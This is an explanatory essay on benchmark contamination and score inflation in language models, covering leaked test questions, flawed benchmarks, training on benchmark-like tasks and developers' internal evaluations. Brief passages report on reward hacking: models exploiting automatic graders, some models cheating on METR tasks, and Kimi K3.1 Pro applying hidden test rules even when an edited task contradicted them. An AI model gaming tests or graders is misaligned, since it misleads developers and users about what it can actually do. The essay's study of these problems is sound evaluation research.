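The study counts a question as leaked only if the model writes the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the official answer together. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a different program that solves the same problem. The study applied this rule to four open base models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks, and also recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

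| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval questions leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K questions leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
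| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, and Tencent's model rose from third to first. Unlike the reuse of ImageNet, these leaks differ greatly between models, so they can easily change the models' ranking.

The adjustment is harsh, though, because it marks a model wrong on every question it can recite, including any it could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit. This implies that ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the questions it could recite. On OpenBookQA, the equivalent figures are 97% and 99%. Leaving out the leaked questions instead of marking them wrong would therefore have lowered the GSM8K score by only about five points and the OpenBookQA score by about one.

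ERNIE may be good at these tests, or it may have memorised the remaining questions too, without being able to recite them exactly. The adjusted score is a lower bound on the model's legitimate score only if the researchers found every leak, and they probably didn't. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval but has its own official solutions. Under the strict rule, only 6.1% of HumanEval+ leaked from ERNIE, although the model could recite nearly all of the original problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that even a count of zero does not show that the training data were clean.

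The study did not test closed models. Its method needs a base model that anyone can run without a stopping point, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally offer outsiders only the finished product. The results therefore show that severe leaks happen in recent models, but not how common they are in frontier models.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Researchers have found leaks in closed models by other means. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to advertise their coding models. Each task comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February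 2026.

OpenAI first asked engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task didn't ask for. A model without inside knowledge could therefore hardly score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

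Inside knowledge helps most on these tasks, because programming skill can't reveal an arbitrary name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly included in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that this setting may have been added around Django 4.1.

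To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. For example, Gemini reproduced the precise change to a rule for valid usernames when given only the task's identification number.

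These examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall or how much that raised its score. The 31 near-impossible tasks give a rough estimate of 6.2 points on a 500-task test. That may be too high, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, or too low, because recall may also have helped it on ordinary tasks. The models may also have learned the repairs from the projects' own public code rather than from copies of the benchmark. A developer that wants its model to know Django can hardly avoid that kind of contamination.

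OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks and no model could recite a complete repair. It later withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, which inflates scores without any leak.

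### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents practical tasks on a computer's command line and grades the results with hidden tests. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules found only in those tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. The earlier Kimi K3 never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

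*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats part of this experiment. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, the model considered a correction that seemed physically sensible but rejected it because of an instruction that didn't exist. It then submitted a value the hidden test accepted.

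| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task normally | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

An AI judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and no human checked its decisions. Some of these rules may also be good guesses, since music textbooks, for example, give standard vocal ranges. But guessing doesn't easily explain why the new model used hidden rules so much more often than the old one, and it is an even weaker explanation for why the new model stuck to a rule that the edited task contradicted.

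Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning. If so, it probably learned the rules in post-training. A model that practises on the benchmark's own tasks can learn a hidden rule from rewards alone, without reading it, because attempts that break the rule fail. Such practice also reveals far more than a leaderboard does, since one attempt at each of 500 tasks returns 500 separate results, or up to 500 bits, while a single overall score gives at most nine. The evidence doesn't show whether Kimi learned the rules this way or from a copy of the tests.

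The effect of the recall on the score is also unclear. If Kimi K3.1 Pro passed all nine tasks in the table's first row, and only because it knew the hidden rules, its score on the 63 tasks was 14 points too high. The true excess is probably smaller, since a model can state a rule and still fail, or pass without needing it.

### How much exposure raises a score

To measure the effect of a leak, researchers need to compare the same model with and without it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task shows a code and four possible values, and only a private list identifies the correct value. A model that has never seen the list can only guess, so it should score 25%.

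Singh trained two adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves) for each model and type of task. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other on the answers to the rest. Each task therefore had one adapter trained on its answer and one that wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't affect the comparison. Singh also tested the adapters on reworded tasks, and on versions with different names and structures but the same answer.

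| Model | Type of task | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

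The gains are all too large to be due to chance, but they are modest given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data. We would expect gains of this size if the models had memorized between 4% and 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. The sizes depend on Singh's settings, such as how strongly the adapter influences the model, so this experiment doesn't justify subtracting six points from a real benchmark score.

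#### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Rylan Schaeffer (not the Joachim Schaeffer who studied Kimi), Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test in the training data. The test has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than models with no copies. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum.

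These models had learned no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they checked. This conflicts with Singh's results less than it seems to, because the two leaks required different things of the models. In *LeakScale*, a model only had to connect a code with one of four values, and the rewording kept that code. In the MATH experiment, a tiny model had to reproduce a whole solution from memory, and one wrong step could ruin it. Longer solutions were harder to reproduce, and adding more randomness to the model's choice of words cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

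Further training on new text weakened the effect. The researchers trained some models for up to 16 times longer and measured how well they predicted the official solutions. Models trained on few or no copies of the test improved, but heavily contaminated models got worse because the copies now made up a smaller share of their training data. This decline began at 32 copies for models with 34 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and at one copy for models with 93 million.

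These numbers are hard to carry over to frontier models. For the largest model in the experiment, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would take about 145,000 copies. Larger datasets may therefore dilute the effect of each copy, but Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from any given number of copies. Nobody has run the experiment at a scale that would show which effect matters more.

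### Reworded copies

Developers usually look for leaks by searching their training data for passages that match the test. GPT-3's developers, for example, searched for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) asked how much such searches miss. They searched a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They looked for "semantic duplicates", differently worded passages that would teach a model to solve a particular test question.

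The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of problems from the competition site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together would have removed 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP. They also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, a leak the Olmo team has since fixed.

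The MBPP figure is less alarming than it seems. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain. A model that learned the solution from such code has learned some programming, the same way a human programmer would.

The training experiments are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on copies of half the questions in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves.

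| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on the half it trained on | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | Exact or reworded copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Reworded copies | 2 points | 7 points |

The model never saw the other half of the questions, so memorised answers cannot explain its gains on them. It must have learned something about how the benchmark's questions work, but this seems to have been narrow, because scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't rise. In a more realistic test, the researchers limited reworded copies to 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the rate in real training data. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo and in two versions of Alibaba's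 Qwen.

The evidence that Olmo learned is stronger than the evidence that its learning was narrow. Olmo scored 28% on the benchmark related to MuSR, where random guessing gives about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show a real but modest improvement in reasoning. Olmo also trained on worked answers from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and some of the gain may come from imitating good reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues report larger gains when a better model wrote the answers.

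These results make contamination hard to distinguish from practice. Training on a reworded copy of a test question can help a model with every question of the same type, whereas a leaked answer helps with only one. If so, removing the copied questions from the test would leave most of the score inflation in place.

### What detection methods miss

Outsiders who suspect a leak can check for it in several ways. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and Singh discuss most of these methods and their weaknesses.

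| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test questions | The training data | Misses reworded and translated copies |
| Check whether the model finds the exact wording unusually probable | The model's probabilities | Some text is predictable without being memorised, and post-training can hide the signal |
| Check whether the model finds the published order of the questions more probable than a shuffled one | The model's probabilities | Misses questions that leaked separately or in another order |
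| Give the model half of a question and ask for the rest | The model's answers | The first half may give away the second |
| Let a base model continue past its answer | A base model | Counts only exact copies |
| Have another model question it about the test | The model's answers | The questioner may give away details |
| Write fresh questions | New questions of equal difficulty | Cannot separate leaks from tuning |

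The method based on question order lets researchers calculate exactly how often it would wrongly flag a model that has never seen the test. This is possible because such a model would not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. The other methods that rely on probabilities offer no such guarantee.

Except for fresh questions, all of these methods test whether a model was exposed to the test questions, not how that exposure affected its score. Singh argues that exposure can easily be a poor guide to the effect. A model may gain nothing from a question in its training data, or it may learn a short, useful fact that leaves no recognisable text behind. Even a model that recites an answer word for word might have been able to work it out without having seen it.

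Efforts to keep test questions out of training data have similar gaps. OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and adding canary strings, unique sequences of characters that developers can use to identify documents and exclude them from training. But a canary string works only if the developer filters for it, and somebody who discusses or rewords a question elsewhere is unlikely to copy the string.

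### Why leaks may matter little for strong models

Leaks probably add little to most scores. Marking every apparently leaked question wrong lowers the averages of the DeepSeek and Tencent base models, which are close to 80%, by only 1.5 and 1.3 points, and even these figures are too high. Up to 0.6 points of each loss comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence can write its partner without having seen it before, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not treat those matches as leaks. Without them, each model loses about one point, even though this method gives no credit for leaked questions the model could have answered on its own.

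A model may also be unable to use an answer it has read in training. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. The programs are well-known open-source projects such as SQLite, so models have probably read their code in training. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents a revised version of the benchmark, argues that having read the code doesn't let a model retrieve it by watching what the program does. The paper compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to answer that B is A. The comparison is an analogy, not a measurement, but it fits the MATH experiment, where small changes to a problem made the memorised solution useless.

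A leak also raises a strong model's score less when the test is easy, as the GSM1k results suggested. This applies less to hard tests such as AIME, and on the flawed SWE-bench tasks, inside knowledge helped even strong models.

Dilution protects mainly against leaks early in training. A few copies of a test among trillions of tokens of web text may have little effect on the finished model. But the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, and Kimi K3.1 Pro probably learned its hidden rules in post-training too. Post-training datasets are much smaller, and little training follows that could weaken what the model has memorised.

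## Training aimed at benchmark-like tasks

After training on half of the MuSR questions, Olmo also did better on the half it had never seen. A developer can get a similar effect without using any test questions, by training on other material that resembles the benchmark's tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. This practice is a large part of what people mean by "benchmaxxing".

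Training on the test task breaks no rule, unlike training on the test questions themselves. A developer who wants a model to answer questions has good reason to train it on questions and answers. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 teams report adding instructions with model responses to the pre-training data, and the StableLM 2 team reports rewriting some of its data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams report trying different mixtures of data and using benchmark scores to choose between them.

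*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. It scores a sample of web documents by how closely they resemble any of more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to predict those scores for billions of other documents. The developer can then favour high-scoring documents. Even these have a similarity to the benchmark examples of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, so a search for copied test questions would probably find very little.

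A model trained on benchmark-like tasks answers more fresh questions of that kind correctly, so a new test like GSM1k would not show a drop in accuracy. It is unclear what else we can infer from the score, such as whether the model is better than a rival trained less on such tasks.

### Equal practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' technical reports began to mention training on benchmark-like material around then. Moving the cutoff by a few months made little difference.

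Newer models often use more computing power, which raises scores by itself. The researchers therefore estimated the newer models' lead at equal pre-training compute, by fitting

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $r$ is the score from random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead.

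They then gave all 56 models the same extra training. They trained each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting it on GSM8K. Many older models rose from the level of random guessing to well above it. Newer models improved much less, so their lead almost disappeared.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave copies of the older models one round of the same practice. The copies improved by slightly more than the newer models' initial lead. When the copies and the originals both received further practice, the difference between them also disappeared.

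| Difference in accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer over older, after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same comparison, after equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Practice also changed the comparison between model families. Before equal practice, Qwen 1.5 was clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, none of the three families outperformed the others at a given amount of compute.

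By the researchers' measure, giving all models the same training on benchmark-like tasks reduced the progress made since November 2023 to about a sixth of its apparent size. This is progress per unit of pre-training compute. Newer models could still be substantially better overall, because scores rose with compute even after this training and developers were using more compute. Some newer models also needed much less compute to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

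### Better scores without more knowledge

Extra training could have helped the older models by teaching them the subject or how to take the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two effects for MMLU by changing how they asked the questions. The usual method lists four options and asks the model to pick one. A "cloze" evaluation instead checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, so the model does not need to be able to answer in multiple-choice format.

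Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze method. Newer models had no clear lead on either until the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Lead, multiple choice | Lead, multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

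Conversely, when the researchers asked the MMLU questions in cloze form, the newer models' lead fell from about seven points to less than one. The questions and answers were the same in both forms, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the lead. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing much more than the older ones.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model some mathematics. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead reflected a real skill that the older models could also acquire. Comparing models after equal training shows which one learns the task best, but it doesn't show that an earlier lead was fake.

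Presentation also affects coding agents' scores, which depend partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and decides when it may try again. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites work on SWE-agent, a harness for coding models, in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. That gain is larger than the newer models' lead on MMLU.

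### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, and scores start to climb sharply once models pass a certain size. Researchers call abilities that appear this way "emergent". A developer could not predict them by testing smaller models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several points during their extra training. The more multiple-choice questions the models had been trained on, the less pre-training compute they needed to score above chance.

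| Practice questions | Compute at which scores rise above guessing (floating-point operations) | Share of variation in scores explained by a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Training on 64,000 practice questions lowered the threshold by a factor of about 23. A model with 410 million parameters could then do what had previously required one with 6.9 billion. Small models evidently had some of the relevant knowledge before this training, but it did not show up in their multiple-choice results.

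On MMLU, the multiple-choice format explains emergence better than all-or-nothing scoring, which was an earlier explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the sharp rise in performance remained when they used the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability a model gives to each option. The rise did not appear under cloze evaluation, where scores improved more smoothly with scale.

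### Rankings after equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare unequal practice among language models to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it, and the researchers propose similarly letting all language models practise for benchmark tasks.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 tuned models, and then ranked the models on every test. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the GSM1k study.)

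They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without extra training to 0.76 with it, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even for GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics, it was only 0.55 before the extra training and rose to 0.84.

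One result suggests that the extra training revealed this agreement rather than created it. A base model's skill at predicting ordinary text, measured before any extra training, also predicted how well it would do on the benchmarks afterwards.

The figures may still overstate how well the method works by a little. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which the extra training gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Their largest model also has 200 times as many parameters as their smallest, and large models tend to beat small ones on most tasks. The order of a few closely matched frontier models could be much less stable, and outsiders usually cannot train those models to check.

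### Reinforcement learning with automatic marking

Most of these models predate the main way that developers now train on benchmark-like tasks, which is reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. Take a programming task that comes with a set of tests:

1. The model attempts the task several times, and its attempts differ because it chooses words partly at random.
2. A computer runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
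3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The process repeats with many other tasks.

In a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the size of the adjustment depends on

$$\frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

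If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the current model solves some of the time, each with clear instructions, a computer environment to work in and a reliable automatic grader. A benchmark that can still distinguish between good models needs much the same things. Vetto recommends ProgramBench's format for training, because each program comes with many separate tests and a partly correct rebuild can earn a partial reward. Developers also judge their training by benchmark scores, so they have reason to keep adding the kinds of training that raise those scores.

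#### How ImageNet kept practice equal

ImageNet models also trained on the test task, since their training and test photographs shared the same set of labels, but the models usually all had the same training data. A researcher whose model confused two breeds of spaniel could change the network or its settings, but did not normally collect more pictures of spaniels.

The benchmark thus guided only the choice of recipe, so Arora and Zhang could describe a successful model in a few hundred bits. A frontier developer can choose the training data with the benchmark in mind, and training on thousands of graded attempts at practice tasks then fits the model's parameters to the benchmark's style. Someone could rebuild such a model from a short recipe only if they also had the practice tasks.

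The old explanations still partly apply. Choosing training tasks that resemble a benchmark's reveals little about the answers to its specific questions, so a model's score can still accurately estimate its performance on new questions of the same type. Rankings are less reliable, because frontier models have been trained on such tasks to different degrees.

#### Credit without doing the task

An automatic grader can also mistakenly accept work that does not do what the task asked. Training then rewards that behaviour and makes it more likely, a problem called grader exploitation. The model learns only to satisfy that grader, whereas practising real solutions teaches it something it might use elsewhere.

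Models can exploit graders during tests as well as during training. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the strongest models became harder to compare in 2026 on tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, partly because some models cheated.

Better graders make benchmarks harder to exploit. ProgramBench kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. Regrading the same attempts with a stricter grader can also show how much of a score came from exploitation, since correct solutions should still pass.

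### Small models that already had the ability

If practice on benchmark-like tasks makes a model better at useful work, the higher score is deserved. This is a good reply to complaints about benchmaxxing, but it depends on the gains carrying over to tasks that look different. On MMLU they mostly did not. The newer models' lead disappeared when the same questions were asked in a different format.

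*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examines small models that other researchers had trained to reason about mathematics. Giving these models equal practice is difficult because some benchmarks, such as AIME, have no official training set. The choice of practice data also matters, since the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset it had trained on.

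Wang and Heckel therefore let each model practise on the test questions without seeing the answers. The model first does reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then attempts the rest many times, and the training software rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Models that practised on only half of MATH-500 scored about as well on the other half, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

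In the published scores, the specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points higher than the original model. After every model had been trained on practice tasks, the gap almost disappeared, and the original beat several of the trained versions. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the answers of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

Rewarding a model for its own most common answer can hardly teach it new mathematics. The original Qwen model must therefore have had most of the ability already, and the published training methods mainly improved how it used that ability on this sort of test. This is still useful to someone solving mathematics problems, but it gives little reason to expect improvement elsewhere.

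The same method can show that a low score is misleading. On a benchmark of real clinical cases, base models scored poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after training for the task.

These mathematics models have only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and they received far less training than a frontier developer would use. More reinforcement learning on more varied tasks might teach skills that the original model lacked, so we can't infer from this result how much frontier models have learned from practice.

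### Frontier models on work that is hard to mark

If training improved frontier models only on the kinds of tasks they trained on, they should improve quickly where computers can check the answers and slowly everywhere else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support for this. It finds that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models must solve without external tools, which developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

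METR's results from November 2026 allow a broader comparison. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Metavert, the horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks that included much longer ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

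METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still seem to be improving in these weaker areas. METR rated the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evaluation designs are hard to mark automatically, so this improvement probably did not come from automatically marked practice on the same task. It could have come from practice on other tasks, better pre-training, or training in which people or other models judged the work.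 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

#### Research work inside OpenAI

Tasks that employees actually need done provide another check, because nobody designed them as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

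| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In March 2026, agents therefore completed less than a quarter of the OpenAI tasks that take a person two to four hours. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 succeeded half the time on METR tasks that take a person about six hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and OpenAI's agents may have used a different model. Real tasks often depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and OpenAI counts a task as a success only if no person had to step in. Even so, a benchmark score can greatly overstate how much work an agent can do alone.

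Success also varied by type of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Coding benchmarks test code writing much more directly than monitoring, so agents' success evidently depends on more than how closely a task resembles a benchmark.

#### Lower scores and slower progress

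*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. His comparison uses METR horizons estimated from a general index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

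Todd (2026) responds to a similar argument in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. He argues that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. He accepts that a few abilities, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average.

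OpenAI's figures support part of each argument. Agents do much worse on OpenAI's internal work than METR's time horizons would suggest, but their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. That improvement would be surprising if recent training had taught them only how to pass benchmarks. So the argument that practice builds real ability is much stronger for today's coding agents than for the older models that had mainly learned to handle multiple choice.

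The case is incomplete because OpenAI's research tasks also involve a lot of programming, and its agents changed in other ways between March and October. A more direct test, which only the developers could run, would be to train two copies of the same frontier model, one with the benchmark-like tasks and one without, and compare them on work that resembles neither those tasks nor the benchmark.

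## A few developers running many internal evaluations

Leaked questions and benchmark-like training both change what a model learns. A score can also be too high because a developer tested many versions of a model and reported the luckiest one. This is the adaptive overfitting that did little harm on ImageNet, where many teams occasionally published results on a shared test. A few companies now build most frontier models, and each can privately score its variants and checkpoints (copies saved during training) as often as it likes.

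### From a crowd of teams to one company

Even before frontier AI models, published image classification results were also often the best of many private attempts. Mania and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate many more models than they publish. To imitate this, they trained 320 versions of a CIFAR-10 network with random settings and saved ten checkpoints of each. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, scores the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint.

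The number of comparisons can grow quickly for a language model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) scored every public checkpoint of six open models on six benchmarks, a total of 467 checkpoints (about 78 per model) and more than 13 million graded answers. Those checkpoints came only from pre-training. A developer then tries different post-training data, rewards and instructions, and may test each combination.

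A company also sees the result of every attempt at every question, not just a total score, and its staff can read the model's work to find out why it failed. OpenAI's engineers, for example, studied the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, although they did so to check the benchmark. ImageNet researchers could also look at individual mistakes, because the validation answers were public, but unlike frontier developers, they normally could not add training data to correct them. Access to this much detail is far from the Ladder's ideal, in which developers respond only to clear new records.

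Outsiders rarely see failed attempts in either case, but many independent teams tend to expose one another's weak results. When one team published a new network design, others tried it on their own problems. If the design had scored well on ImageNet only by luck, it didn't help them, so they had no reason to keep using it. The nine influential designs in the ImageNot study had all survived this process, which may be one reason their ranking held up so well.

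Outsiders cannot do the same for a closed frontier model, because they lack its training data and recipe and usually the computing power to repeat the training. The company's later models provide a partial check. If a training method only seemed to work, it probably won't help when the company uses it again, but by then the earlier model's score will already be public.

### What developers reveal about their testing

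Some open developers explain which tests guided their decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a development suite of 43 tasks, with more than four times as many benchmarks as the team used for Olmo 2. The team used an easier set for decisions about small models and a main set for decisions about the final pre-training run. To prevent overfitting to the suite, the team held out four other benchmarks: MMLU Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP and BBH. Readers can compare progress on the suite with progress on the held-out benchmarks.

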